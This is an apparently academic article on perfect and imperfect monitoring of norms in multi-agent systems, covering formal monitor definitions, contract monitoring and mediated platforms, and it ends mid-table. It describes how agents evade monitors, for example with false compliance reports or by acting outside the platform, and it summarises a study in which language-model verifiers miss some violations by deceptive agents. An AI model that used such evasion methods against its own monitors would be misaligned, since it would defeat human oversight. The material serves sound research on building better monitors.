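# Perfect and imperfect monitoring of norm compliance in multi-agent systems

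## Norms, monitors and missed violations

A multi-agent system is a physical or digital environment in which several autonomous agents (people, robots or programs) pursue their own goals. Its designer can steer them with norms, which are rules that the agents are able to break, usually with a penalty for doing so. A system with such rules is called a normative multi-agent system. It depends on a monitor, a mechanism that observes what the agents do and judges whether they broke a norm.

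Monitoring is perfect when the monitor's verdict on whether an agent has violated a norm is always right. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, observed that earlier designs had generally assumed perfect monitoring implicitly. Real monitors are imperfect. Speed cameras cover only parts of a motorway, because equipment along the whole length would cost too much, and a program that checks a lecturer's message to a student will struggle to tell whether it contains proper feedback. As a result, some violations go unnoticed. With some monitors, agents are also punished for violations they did not commit.

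The problem is hardest to avoid in open systems, where agents from different owners come and go and the designer cannot inspect how they work. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody knows the agents' internal architecture, so outward behaviour is the only evidence. Even that evidence may be hard to link to a particular agent, because in many open systems an agent can leave and rejoin under another identity, according to *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016).

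Norms come in two basic forms. An obligation requires agents to bring something about, such as lecturers returning feedback by a university's deadline. A prohibition forbids something, such as driving above 60 mph. A monitor needs only one reliable observation of a car at 80 mph to establish that the driver broke the prohibition. To establish that a lecturer broke the obligation, it has to confirm that the feedback was not returned at any point up to the deadline, and a single gap in the record can leave the question open.

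### Preventing a violation or punishing it

A designer who wants agents to respect a norm can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes this as closing off some of the paths a system could otherwise take. The designer can also leave the paths open and respond afterwards with a sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation or to compliance, which includes rewards. In work on monitoring, however, the term nearly always means a penalty, such as a fine.

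Sanctions need a monitor, since nobody can fine a driver whose speed went unobserved. Regimentation needs one only when the environment imposes the norms from outside. In their survey for *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan distinguish this from building norms into an agent's own decision-making. An agent that cannot choose a forbidden action needs no monitoring, but an environment has to detect a forbidden action before it can ignore it or undo its effects. One device in the survey, the truncation automaton, reads each action that a system attempts and halts the system at the first forbidden one, so it cannot stop an action it cannot detect. In an open system, where other people write the agents, regimentation can only be imposed from outside.

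One reason to let agents break norms is that regimenting every action, so that no violation can occur, is often difficult or impossible (Criado and Such 2015, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*). Regimentation also takes away autonomy, which is sometimes worth having. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. A taxi that physically could not speed would keep to the limit even when its passenger needed it to go faster. They also warn against turning norms into hard constraints when an activity moves online, where constraints are easy to impose. In their view, this can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe.

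### The cycle of observing, evaluating and sanctioning

Enforcement by sanctions runs as a loop. In the version that Alechina and colleagues describe, whenever an agent's action changes the environment, a normative organisation (the part of the system in charge of the norms) determines which obligations and prohibitions have newly come into force, checks whether agents have obeyed or violated the ones already in force, and imposes sanctions for the violations. The interpreter for 2OPL, a programming language for writing such organisations, implements this loop. In each cycle, it first observes the agents' messages and actions, then computes their effects on the shared environment and applies the norms and sanctions.

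The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a library with two rules. The first classifies a state as a violation if an agent has a book and the book is late. The second attaches a fine to that violation. Both rules operate on recorded facts, so a gap in observation affects every later step. If the system doesn't record that the book is late, the violation rule doesn't apply and the borrower isn't fined, even though both rules are correct.

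A detected violation does not always lead to a sanction. The speeding taxi might carry a sick passenger on one trip and a passenger who merely wants to arrive sooner on another. A monitor should return the same verdict for both trips, because the taxi broke the speed limit each time. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore put a separate assessment between monitoring and response, in which the fine is waived for the emergency and imposed for the other trip. A waived fine is not a monitoring failure, so the number of sanctions is a poor measure of how many violations were detected.

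### Systems, runs and norms

Saying exactly what a monitor misses requires an exact description of what could have happened. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) describe everything that can happen with a transition system, which consists of a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of transitions that fix which state can directly follow which. Every state has at least one successor and is labelled with the basic facts that hold in it. A run is one complete possible history, represented as an infinite path that begins in the starting state and follows a transition at every step. If nothing more happens, the run repeats the same state forever.

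In their example, two cars approach a bottleneck in a road from opposite directions. Each car is before the bottleneck, on it or past it, which gives nine states. At each step a car can wait or move forward, but it cannot reverse. The norm gives the car from the right priority while both cars are before the bottleneck, and it forbids both cars from being on the bottleneck at the same time.

On this approach, a norm $N$ is a subset of $R$, the set of all runs of the system, containing the runs that are acceptable. A run complies with the norm if it belongs to $N$ and violates it otherwise. The definition does not depend on where the norm came from, such as a legislator or habit.

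Consider three runs of the two cars:

- The right-hand car crosses while the other waits, and then the left-hand car crosses. This run complies.
- The left-hand car crosses first while the other waits, which breaks the priority rule.
- The right-hand car enters the bottleneck and the left-hand car drives in to meet it, which breaks the rule against sharing.

In the model all three can end in the same state, with both cars past the bottleneck. The final state alone therefore cannot reveal whether anyone broke the norm, which is a good reason to define norms over whole runs. (A run in which both cars wait forever complies as well. The norm does not require anybody to get across.)

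Acceptable runs cannot be listed one by one when there are infinitely many, so Bulling and colleagues mostly write norms in linear-time temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds. The examples here need only two of its operators, "next" and "always". "Next" shifts a statement one step ahead, so "next, the left-hand car is on the bottleneck" is true at a given moment if the car is there one step later. "Always" extends a statement over the rest of the run, so "always, at least one car is off the bottleneck" is true of a run if no state in it has both cars on the bottleneck. This formula expresses the rule against sharing. The priority rule uses both operators: "always, if both cars are in front of the bottleneck, then it is not the case that next, the left-hand car is on it". Some norms, in the sense of sets of runs, cannot be expressed by such a formula, but those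 studied in monitoring research usually can.

### What a perfect monitor has to do

Bulling and colleagues describe perfect monitors as ones that "can fully observe all agents' activities and correctly evaluate them" against the norms. A monitor can therefore be imperfect because it fails to observe some activities or because it evaluates them incorrectly.

Observation fails when the monitor does not receive part of the run. For example, a sensor might register only that the right-hand car has arrived in front of the bottleneck, or only that some car is on the bottleneck. Neither reading shows which car went first. The monitor may therefore be unable to determine whether the norm was violated, even if it applies the norm correctly to the data it has.

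Evaluation fails when the monitor has the relevant record but judges it wrongly. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulate language-model agents competing in three settings. In one, agents market products on social media under advertising standards that forbid deceptive claims. To determine which agents broke the norms, Ye and Steinhardt use a language model, which reads each agent's actions over three recent rounds and scores the latest round 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. They checked this verifier against a more expensive one. The two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, depending on the setting, and the cheaper verifier flagged too few in every setting. Because the more expensive verifier is also a language model, the comparison cannot measure how many violations both missed.

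The boundary between the two failures is not always sharp. In the university case, the program has the lecturer's entire message. It can confirm that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment, but it cannot tell whether the feedback is any good. One could call that a failure to evaluate. Alechina and colleagues treat it as a limit on observation, because "the feedback is proper" is a fact about the state that the monitor cannot query. Which description fits better depends on how much interpretation counts as observing.

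A monitor can be perfect only relative to a particular norm. A roadside device that measures speed accurately may be a perfect monitor for the speed limit at that spot, but it is useless for monitoring a seat belt rule.

### Verdicts and outcomes

A monitor with incomplete information needs a way to abstain, so most formal treatments allow three verdicts: violation, compliance and undecided. Bulling and colleagues call the third "indifference", Alechina and colleagues call it "undefined", and Ye and Steinhardt's verifier represents it with a score of 0.5. Each verdict can occur whether the norm was actually violated or followed, so there are six possible outcomes.

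| What happened | Verdict: violation | Verdict: compliance | Verdict: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent violated the norm | Detected violation | Missed violation | Missed violation |
| Nobody violated the norm | False alarm | Confirmed compliance | Unconfirmed compliance |

Two cells in the top row carry the same label because neither involves a verdict of violation, so normally no sanction follows. An undecided verdict still shows the designer where the monitor lacked information, and somebody could follow it up, whereas a mistaken verdict of compliance gives no reason to investigate further.

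The designer chooses how to treat undecided cases. Ye and Steinhardt count only a score of 1 as a violation, so they treat uncertain cases as compliant. Treating every uncertain case as a violation would catch more offenders but also punish more innocent agents. The harm from these wrongful punishments depends on the sanction. A lecturer who wrongly receives a reminder is briefly irritated, whereas an agent wrongly removed from Ye and Steinhardt's simulations earns nothing for the rest of the run.

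Even a monitor that observes everything can return an undecided verdict, because runs are infinite and it has observed only the beginning of one. The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* sets out the usual remedy, which comes from research on checking software while it runs. A partial run violates a norm if no continuation could satisfy it, satisfies the norm if every continuation would, and is undecided otherwise. While both cars are waiting at the bottleneck, the verdict is undecided. Once both are past it, the verdict is final, since they cannot reverse. With a speed limit, one offence is enough for a final verdict of violation, but the verdict on a driver who has not yet offended stays undecided because they may still speed later. Imperfect monitoring concerns a different kind of undecided verdict, where the violation has already taken place but the monitor cannot detect it.

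The term "false negative" has opposite meanings in two of these papers. Bulling and colleagues (2013) count compliance as the positive answer, so their false negative is a monitor reporting a violation when there was none. Alechina and colleagues (2014) count a detected violation as positive, so their false negative is a violation that the monitor misses. Ye and Steinhardt's usage matches the 2014 paper's, since their false positives are well-behaved agents that the mechanism removed.

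Swapping the labels does not quite translate one paper's terms into the other's, because Bulling and colleagues do not count an undecided verdict as a classification error. Their "false positive" therefore covers only violations that the monitor declares compliant, whereas "missed violation" also includes those it leaves undecided. A "false alarm" is a reported violation that did not happen, which is called a "false negative" in the 2013 paper and a "false positive" almost everywhere else.

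## Contract monitoring that trusts its observers to see everything

If a contract monitor raises a false alarm, a company could be fined even though it kept its promises. A missed violation could leave the company's partner without compensation. Modgil, Oren and colleagues (2015) argue in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* that either risk discourages companies from taking part in automated contracting. In their framework, first presented in 2009, the parties agree in advance what will count as a violation and whom they trust to report it. The framework then treats those reports as accurate, so it assumes perfect detection.

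The framework divides enforcement among observers, monitors and managers. Observers report whether particular facts hold. Monitors compare these reports with the norms to check whether anyone has broken one, and managers impose the sanctions. Since observers don't interpret anything, almost anything can serve as one, including a bank, a website or a person. The monitor cannot access the agents' internal reasoning.

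The parties should not report on themselves. Suppose a finance department has to pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier's word is the only evidence of payment, the supplier can take the money, keep quiet and leave the department to face a sanction. Modgil and colleagues call this kind of false alarm "sanction imposition". If a message from the department is enough, the department can send one without paying, a missed violation they call "sanction avoidance". To prevent both, the two sides can agree that money in the supplier's account counts as payment and that a trusted third party, such as the bank, will report it.

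### A repair clause from order to verdict

Modgil and colleagues tried out the framework by building a prototype that monitors an aerospace contract. An engine manufacturer called Rolling Royce orders repairs from a service site called Heathhedge, which must repair each engine within seven days of receiving the order.

The framework describes every norm by five components. For this clause they are:

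- **Type:** obligation.
- **Activation:** Heathhedge receives an order at time $T$.
- **Condition:** the engine is repaired, or the seven days are not yet over.
- **Expiration:** the engine is repaired, or the seven days are over.
- **Target:** Heathhedge.

The monitor tracks the clause with a transition network, a diagram of the states a single norm can be in and the possible moves between them. Every norm has the same five states: abstract (nothing has triggered it yet), activated, violated, not violated and expired. The label on each arrow lists the facts that must hold before the monitor can follow the arrow, and the observer responsible for each fact. Reports from anyone else have no effect. When an order arrives, the monitor makes a copy of the network for that engine, so it can follow several repairs at once.

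Let $r$ stand for "the engine is repaired" and $t$ for the current time in days. Heathhedge is in the clear as long as

$$r \vee (t \le T + 7),$$

meaning that the engine is repaired or there is still time. The arrow to the violated state carries the negation of this formula,

$$\neg r \wedge \neg (t \le T + 7),$$

meaning that the engine is not repaired and time has run out.

The monitor cannot inspect an engine, so it needs observable evidence for $r$. The prototype assumes the parties have agreed to accept a message from Heathhedge reporting the repair. A single observer relays every message that the two companies and their part suppliers exchange, and the monitor updates its networks once a second. Modgil and colleagues ran the clause through two scenarios, compressing each day into a minute. Heathhedge sends the message on day 4 in the first scenario and never sends it in the second.

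| Day | Information reaching the monitor | State of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, both scenarios | The order has arrived | Activated, then not violated |
| 4, first scenario | Heathhedge has sent the repair message | Expired, with the obligation fulfilled |
| 8, second scenario | The deadline has passed without a repair message | Violated, then expired |

On day 8 the monitor could follow the arrow to "violated" or the one to "expired", and it has to try "violated" first. If it went straight from "not violated" to "expired", it would record the obligation as fulfilled. Once it reaches "violated", it notifies the manager.

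The order also activates a prohibition on buying parts for the engine from a manufacturer called Cmans. The network for this clause stays in "not violated" until the observer reports that Heathhedge has ordered a part, such as a bearing, from Cmans, and then moves to "violated".

The manager may get a correct verdict without an explanation, because the monitor receives only the facts that its norms mention. If a late part delayed the repair but the contract has no clause about deliveries, the monitor will report the violation without its cause. Modgil and colleagues propose adding networks that track such events purely to explain violations.

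### Where perfect detection enters

If the reports are correct and complete, the monitor reaches the right verdict mechanically. Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues (2009) write in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, a case study by largely the same group, that trusted observers give "some measure of assurance" that the monitor reports a violation if and only if one took place. Whether it does so depends on the evidence the parties choose, the observers' accuracy and how the monitor interprets the absence of a report.

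Under the repair clause, Heathhedge could send its message on day 4 without having touched the engine, and the monitor would report the obligation as fulfilled. Modgil and colleagues point this out themselves and call the choice of evidence "unwise". The monitor is perfect for the norm "send a repair message within seven days", but for the norm "repair the engine within seven days" it misses every violation that Heathhedge covers up with a false message.

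Modgil and colleagues base the agreement on the philosopher John Searle's account of institutional facts, in which something counts as a payment, for example, because people collectively accept it as one. This works well for preventing disputes, since a company that has agreed to the evidence cannot easily contest a sanction later. But it cannot make the evidence reliable, because the engine may not run even when the parties agree that a message counts as fulfilling the contract.

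The monitor relies on accurate observers even when the evidence is well chosen. The framework generally assigns each fact to a single observer, so the monitor has no second report to compare. Modgil and colleagues suggest that norms could govern the observers too. They say an eBay customer would be more likely to trust reports from PayPal, which eBay then owned, if PayPal faced sanctions for misreporting. Someone would then have to observe PayPal, and that observer would also have to be trusted. Modgil and colleagues claim only that such norms would reduce the potential for collusion.

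The treatment of silence is easy to overlook, because it appears in a footnote. The prototype takes "Heathhedge did not send the message" to be true whenever it cannot establish that Heathhedge did send it. Programmers call this negation as failure. It is harmless if the observer catches every message, but suppose that it misses one:

- If the lost message was the report of a repair, the monitor declares a violation on day 8. This is a false alarm.
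- If the lost message was an order to Cmans, the prohibition stays in "not violated". This is a missed violation.

The same gap in the record therefore harms Heathhedge under one clause and protects it under the other. The monitor does not signal that it lacks information in either case, since none of the five states means "unknown". A delayed report can do as much damage as a lost one. The monitor deletes its copy of the network when the norm expires, so a report of the day 4 repair that arrives on day 9 has no network to update, and the verdict stands.

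### Platforms that every message passes through

If an event cannot happen without the observer's involvement, the lack of a report is good evidence that it did not happen. *Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) describes a system with this property for groups of programs written by different organisations. Each agent communicates through a controller, a trusted program that holds a copy of the group's rules. The controller checks each outgoing message against the rules and forwards, changes or ignores it accordingly. It also keeps a record about the agent that the agent cannot edit. A controller at the receiving end applies the same rules when the message arrives.

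The main example is about protecting a shared database from overuse. A client may send a query only if it has some budget left, each query uses one unit, and clients can give units to one another. The controller keeps the balance, so a client that has run out cannot get a query through.

In an amended version, a client that sends no queries for 10 seconds has to return its unused budget. Enforcing this requires evidence that the client did nothing, and the need for such evidence makes obligations like the lecturer's hard to monitor. Here the evidence is easy to get because every query passes through the controller. If the controller has handled no queries from the client for 10 seconds, the client has sent none. The controller then returns the budget itself, so the client has no chance to disobey.

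Minsky and Ungureanu state that their guarantee holds only if all of the group's messages pass through controllers that apply the same rules, and those controllers work correctly. To secure the first condition, a controller attaches to each message a hash of its rules, a short code computed from their text. The receiving controller accepts the message only if this hash matches that of its own rules. The second condition is easier to meet because the paper deals only with accidental violations, such as those caused by bugs. If agents might cheat deliberately, somebody also has to certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and the controllers have to sign their messages.

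Even then, the guarantee covers only the messages that the rules regulate. Joining a group is voluntary, so the budget rule restricts overuse only if the database refuses queries sent by any other route. The rules do not cover the database's replies, and the controllers would not respond if it never answered.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) used mediation for electronic institutions, which are software environments that regulate how agents deal with each other. In its example, traders enter a meeting room, where a manager matches them by the goods that interest them, and then move to a trading room to hold an auction. Each room has a protocol that fixes which messages an agent in a given role can send at each point. After a round of bids and offers, for instance, the protocol can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer. The agents never interact directly. Their messages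 pass through AMELI, middleware between the agents and the communication network, which filters out any message that breaks the protocol.

An institution of this kind can also impose obligations, but only to send a particular message in a particular room. AMELI keeps a list of outstanding obligations and removes each one when the agent fulfils it. It needs no outside evidence, because the required message must pass through AMELI. If the message announces a delivery of goods, however, AMELI can confirm that the agent sent the message but not that the delivery took place.

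### Why designers assumed perfect detection

Few papers argue for perfect monitoring, which fits Alechina and colleagues' remark that earlier designs assumed it implicitly. Modgil and colleagues found that earlier work on contracts tended to favour a single trusted intermediary able to gather all the information that monitoring required. They also insist on accurate observers, on the grounds that companies will not take part without them. This explains why a designer would want accurate observers but gives no reason to expect to find them. Other explanations for assuming perfect monitoring rest to varying degrees on inference.

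One possible reason for assuming that observers see everything is that researchers were mainly interested in how norms change behaviour, and monitoring was only a means to that end. None of these papers gives this as a justification, but Modgil and colleagues' review makes it plausible. They found much more work on languages for representing contracts than on architectures for monitoring them accurately. One project they discuss described its monitoring component only in abstract terms because it focused on how agents acquire roles and responsibilities. Many architectures for normative systems likewise included a monitor that nobody implemented, so their designers never saw the monitoring errors that would have led them to question the assumption.

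The way designers wrote norms probably mattered more. Modgil and colleagues observe that most of the approaches they reviewed used the same data structure to represent a norm and to monitor it, which forced designers to express norms in terms of observable events. They present this as a limitation. The link to perfect monitoring is an inference, but a small one, because if a norm mentions only events that the system already records, there is nothing for the monitor to miss. The library rule, for example, applies to the recorded fact that a book is late.

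Their own framework separates what the parties want, a repaired engine, which the contract states, from the evidence for it, which the transition network states. This is an improvement because the contract can express the real goal, but it also opens the gap that Heathhedge's false message exploits. In *Normative Monitoring*, Alvarez-Napagao, Aldewereld and colleagues (2011) found the same gap in most theoretical frameworks, which they wrote lacked a proper implementation of the connection between raw events and the institutional facts that norms refer to.

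Mediation is the best-documented reason to trust that observers see everything. Minsky and Ungureanu use it to guarantee that, given their two conditions, nobody can forge a message that appears to follow the group's rules. Esteva and colleagues rely on it to keep every interaction within the institution's protocols. This reason applies only partly to the aerospace contract. The prototype's observer relays every message, so it can monitor orders for parts, but relaying messages doesn't let it observe repairs, which take place in a workshop.

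The idea that observation takes no resources fits some of these systems better than others. Modgil and colleagues leave resource use out of their framework without explaining why, and they describe work by Fagundes and colleagues, who weigh the intensity of enforcement against the resources it takes, as a possible extension. Minsky and Ungureanu, by contrast, objected to a central coordinator because it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and they spread the work over many controllers instead. They wanted a more efficient way to check every message, so their confidence in complete observation cannot have come from ignoring the resources it takes.

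Not all work on contract monitoring assumed that observers see everything. Modgil and colleagues report that Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum were already working with fallible observers in 2002. Each observer reported what state it believed a contract to be in, and the system combined the reports to find the most likely state. Modgil and colleagues also cite Bulling and colleagues, who by 2015 had studied norms that no single monitor can check. Even so, limited observation and erroneous monitors were still open problems in 2018.

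### Where the assumption holds and where it fails

Perfect detection is a reasonable assumption when the norm concerns only operations inside software that the designer controls. An auction platform can detect every late bid, and a database controller can detect every query that exceeds a budget. The assumption also requires that agents have no other way to perform the regulated action, and that the software works correctly and keeps up with the traffic.

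In these conditions, though, the designer often has less need to detect violations, because software that reads every message before delivering it can usually block the forbidden ones, as law-governed interaction and AMELI both do. Detection remains useful for obligations that the platform cannot carry out on an agent's behalf. For example, the platform cannot make a trader decide to confirm a sale, but it can detect that the trader missed the deadline.

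The simplest way to defeat such a system is to act outside it. Heathhedge could order its bearing from Cmans by telephone, and the prototype would still report compliance. Two traders could fix a price before they enter the auction, and every message they then sent would be valid.

Noise can produce wrong verdicts even when the agents are honest. If a bank's software attributes a payment to the wrong customer, the bank's report is wrong, and with only one observer for each fact, the monitor bases its verdict on that report. A second observer would reveal the disagreement, but the monitor would then need a rule for deciding which report to believe, and the transition networks do not include one.

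Better evidence also tends to cost more. The parties could replace Heathhedge's message with a report from an independent inspector who tests each engine. Heathhedge could then no longer pass off an untouched engine as repaired, but somebody would have to pay for every inspection. In very large systems, checking every event may be infeasible even when they all happen in software, so a designer may have to settle for a known probability of detecting each violation.

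Some norms depend on facts that no available sensor can detect, such as whether a lecturer's feedback is good. The parties then have to agree on an observable substitute, and the monitor reports compliance even when an agent satisfies only the substitute.

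## Monitors defined by the runs they cannot tell apart

The monitor in the aerospace prototype had no state for "unknown", so one lost message was enough to produce a wrong verdict. Bulling and colleagues instead build missing information into the definition of a monitor. For example, if a sensor registers only that some car is on the bottleneck, several runs fit the reading, and the monitor's verdict has to take all of them into account.

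A monitor is a function $m$ that maps each run $r$ to a set of runs $m(r)$. If $r$ is what actually happened, $m(r)$ contains every run that the monitor's observations do not rule out. A camera with its lens cap on rules out nothing, so $m(r)$ is the set of all runs, $R$, for every $r$. A monitor that observes everything has $m(r) = \{r\}$. Most real monitors fall between these two extremes.

The definition doesn't specify how the monitor arrives at this set, so it applies to cameras, message logs and human inspectors. It requires only that a given run always produces the same set. A sensor that works on some days and fails on others fits the definition only if the description of a run includes whether the sensor was working.

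### Correct, consistent, broken and ideal monitors

Bulling and colleagues define four properties that a monitor can have:

- **Correct:** $r \in m(r)$ for every run $r$. The monitor never rules out the run that actually happened.
- **Ideal:** $m(r) = \{r\}$ for every run $r$. The monitor always identifies the actual run.
- **Broken:** $m(r) = \varnothing$ for at least one run $r$. In that case, the monitor's observations fit nothing that the system can do.
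- **Consistent:** if $r_1$ and $r_2$ both belong to $m(r_3)$, then $r_1 \in m(r_2)$ and $r_2 \in m(r_1)$. If the monitor cannot choose between two runs, it also fails to tell them apart when one of them is the actual run.

An ideal monitor is always correct, and a correct monitor is never broken, because $m(r)$ contains at least $r$ itself. A noisy camera, for example, is incorrect if it registers events that never happened. The aerospace prototype is also incorrect if it can lose messages, because treating a lost message as one that nobody sent rules out the actual run.

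A monitor can be consistent without being correct. For example, a camera stuck replaying footage of one run, $r_0$, has $m(r) = \{r_0\}$ for every run $r$. It satisfies the definition of consistency because $r_0$ is the only run it ever reports as possible, but it is wrong about every other run.

A monitor can also be correct without being consistent. Suppose a speed detector allows for an error of 5 mph on either side of a car's true speed. If the car drives at a steady 60 mph, the range of possible speeds is 55 to 65, and if it drives at a steady 65, the range is 60 to 70. The detector is correct because the true speed is always in the range. It is not consistent because the range for 60 includes 65, but the range for 65 excludes 55, which is also in the range for 60.

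A monitor that is both correct and consistent sorts the runs into separate classes. The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose that $r' \in m(r)$. Correctness gives $r \in m(r)$, so both runs belong to $m(r)$, and consistency then gives $r \in m(r')$. If the monitor considers $r'$ possible when $r$ happens, it therefore also considers $r$ possible when $r'$ happens.
2. Now take any $r'' \in m(r')$. By the first step, $r$ belongs to $m(r')$ as well, so consistency gives $r'' \in m(r)$. Everything in $m(r')$ is therefore in $m(r)$. The same argument with the two runs swapped gives the reverse, so $m(r) = m(r')$.

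The sets for any two runs are therefore either identical or have no run in common, and every run belongs to exactly one class. The monitor cannot distinguish runs in the same class because it produces the same set for all of them. The speed detector's ranges do not form classes because they overlap without being identical.

A monitor that accurately records some features of a run and ignores the rest always has both properties. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines an observer this way. Each step of a run consists of a set of facts, and the observer receives only the visible ones. Two histories are indistinguishable if they are identical after removing the invisible facts.

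### From possible runs to a verdict

The verdict depends on whether the runs in $m(r)$ agree about the norm $N$:

- **Violation:** every run in $m(r)$ violates $N$.
- **Compliance:** every run in $m(r)$ complies with $N$.
- **Undecided:** $m(r)$ contains at least one run of each kind.

This rule demands unanimity. If a thousand possible runs violate the norm and one complies, the verdict is still undecided.

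When a broken monitor makes $m(r)$ empty, the set contains no run that complies and no run that violates, so the conditions for both definite verdicts hold at once. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this contradiction by adding a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for observations that fit no run allowed by its assumptions about the system.

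A monitor is sound for a particular norm if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it is both. These terms concern only violations, so a sufficient monitor may still fail to confirm that somebody complied.

Suppose a guard relies on a burglar alarm that sounds during every break-in and at no other time. The guard believes the alarm when it sounds but doesn't know that it never misses a break-in, so the verdict on every silent night is undecided. Together, the guard and the alarm are sufficient for the norm against breaking in, but they are not a perfect monitor, because a perfect monitor is never undecided.

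This can happen only because the guard is an inconsistent monitor. On a quiet night the guard cannot rule out a break-in, but during a break-in the guard can tell that the night is not quiet. A correct and consistent monitor can leave a compliant run undecided only if the run's class also contains a violating run, which is then also undecided. If such a monitor detects every violation, it therefore also confirms every case of compliance.

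Bollig proves a similar result with a time limit, for errors in a system rather than violations of a norm. An observer always knows about an error within $D$ steps if and only if it can confirm, $D$ steps late, that no error has occurred.

### A monitor that sees only the first step

Bulling and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a three-state system. It starts in $q_0$, moves to either $q_1$ or $q_2$, returns to $q_0$, and repeats this forever, with either move possible each time. The system could represent a robot that repeatedly leaves its depot, $q_0$, for either a permitted room, $q_1$, or a forbidden room, $q_2$. The norm is that the robot never enters the forbidden room. The only run that complies is the one in which every trip goes to the permitted room.

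The monitor observes only where the robot goes on its first trip, so it sorts the runs into two classes, those that begin with a trip to $q_1$ and those that begin with one to $q_2$.

| Run | Norm | Runs the monitor considers possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trip to $q_1$ | Complies | All runs with a first trip to $q_1$ | Undecided |
| First trip to $q_1$, all later trips to $q_2$ | Violates | All runs with a first trip to $q_1$ | Undecided |
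| First trip to $q_2$, all later trips to $q_1$ | Violates | All runs with a first trip to $q_2$ | Violation |

The monitor misses the violation in the second run, where the robot enters the forbidden room on every trip but the first. It cannot report this violation because a robot that never enters the room would have made the same first trip. The monitor is sound, since it reports a violation only after a first trip to $q_2$. It is not complete and never confirms compliance, because the only compliant run is in the same class as the second run.

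For a different norm, "the first trip does not go to the forbidden room", the same monitor is perfect.

The example also shows how strict the unanimity rule is. Only one of the infinitely many runs that begin with a trip to $q_1$ complies. If the robot chose each room by tossing a coin, it would avoid the forbidden room on the next $n$ trips with probability $(1/2)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so it would almost certainly break the norm sooner or later. The monitor's verdict would still be undecided, because the model has no probabilities and one compliant run is enough to block a verdict of violation.

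### Why a correct monitor is always sound

The monitor in the example is sound because it is correct, and every correct monitor is sound for every norm. Suppose a correct monitor reports a violation when the actual run is $r$. By the verdict rule, every run in $m(r)$ violates the norm. Since the monitor is correct, $r$ is in $m(r)$, so $r$ violates the norm and the report is true.

Bulling and colleagues state this result for monitors built from temporal logic formulas, which are always correct, but their proof relies only on that correctness. A correct monitor therefore never raises a false alarm, and the same reasoning shows that it never declares a violating run compliant.

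A correct monitor can fail only by leaving the verdict undecided. It misses a violation $r$ exactly when $m(r)$ contains a compliant run, because it cannot tell the two runs apart. Detecting the violation requires either evidence that separates $r$ from the compliant runs, such as footage from a second camera, or better knowledge of which runs are possible. Applying the norm more carefully to the same set of runs cannot help.

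A sanctioning policy cannot make up for the missing evidence either, because any response based only on the monitor's output must be the same for all runs the monitor cannot tell apart. A designer who sanctioned every undecided run would punish the robot even if it never went near the forbidden room.

All this depends on the monitor being correct, and negation as failure can also make monitors incorrect in settings other than contracts. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out that standard methods for checking running software assume the monitor perceives everything accurately. Their main example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One of its rules is that it must not abandon its mission and return to base unless there is gamma radiation.

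The rover's monitor sometimes cannot tell gamma radiation from alpha or beta. In one run the rover detects gamma radiation and returns to base, as the rule allows. A standard monitor receives no report of gamma radiation, treats it as absent and falsely reports a violation. Ferrando and Malvone's monitor marks the type of radiation as unknown and leaves the verdict undecided. They prove that whenever their monitor gives a definite verdict, a monitor with perfect information would give the same one. This is a counterpart to the soundness of correct monitors, although they do not cite the 2013 model.

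Their monitor has six verdicts instead of three. Besides "satisfied" and "violated", it has one for questions it will never be able to settle and three for questions that are still open in different ways. The designer can therefore tell whether waiting might settle the question or someone has to investigate by other means.

Ferrando and Malvone's method can be undecided when the unanimity rule would not be. If the monitor cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain, the method records the two together as present if the barrel has both, absent if it has neither, and unknown if it has exactly one. For a barrel with a cut and no rust, it evaluates "there is a cut or a rust stain" as unknown, even though the statement is true in every run that would produce this record. Because the method evaluates a rule piece by piece, it can lose information that comparing whole runs would preserve.

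### Monitors that test a single formula

The simplest monitor in the 2013 paper tests whether a run satisfies one temporal logic formula, $\xi$. It has at most two classes, the runs that pass the test and the runs that fail it:

$$m_\xi(r) = \{\, r' \in R : r' \text{ satisfies } \xi \text{ if and only if } r \text{ does} \,\}.$$

The monitor in the robot example is of this kind. Let $p$ mean that the robot is not in the forbidden room. The monitor tests "next, $p$", while the norm is "always, $p$".

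Bulling and colleagues' Theorem 1 identifies the norms for which such a monitor is sufficient. Let $\chi$ be a norm written as a formula. The monitor $m_\xi$ is sufficient for $\chi$ on a given system if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- every run of the system complies with $\chi$;
- every run of the system violates $\chi$;
- $\xi$ is equivalent to $\chi$ on that system;
- $\xi$ is equivalent to the negation of $\chi$ on that system.

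In the first two cases the norm is trivial, since the verdict is known before anyone observes anything. In the other two, some runs comply with the norm and others violate it. A sufficient monitor cannot have a class that mixes compliant and violating runs, so with only two classes, all the compliant runs must be in one and all the violating runs in the other. Passing the test therefore means compliance in one case and violation in the other.

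A monitor that tests anything else leaves some violations undecided but may still detect others. How useful it is depends on which of its classes are mixed. The following tests illustrate this for a norm against ever driving above 60 mph.

| Test | Cars that pass | Cars that fail | What the monitor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
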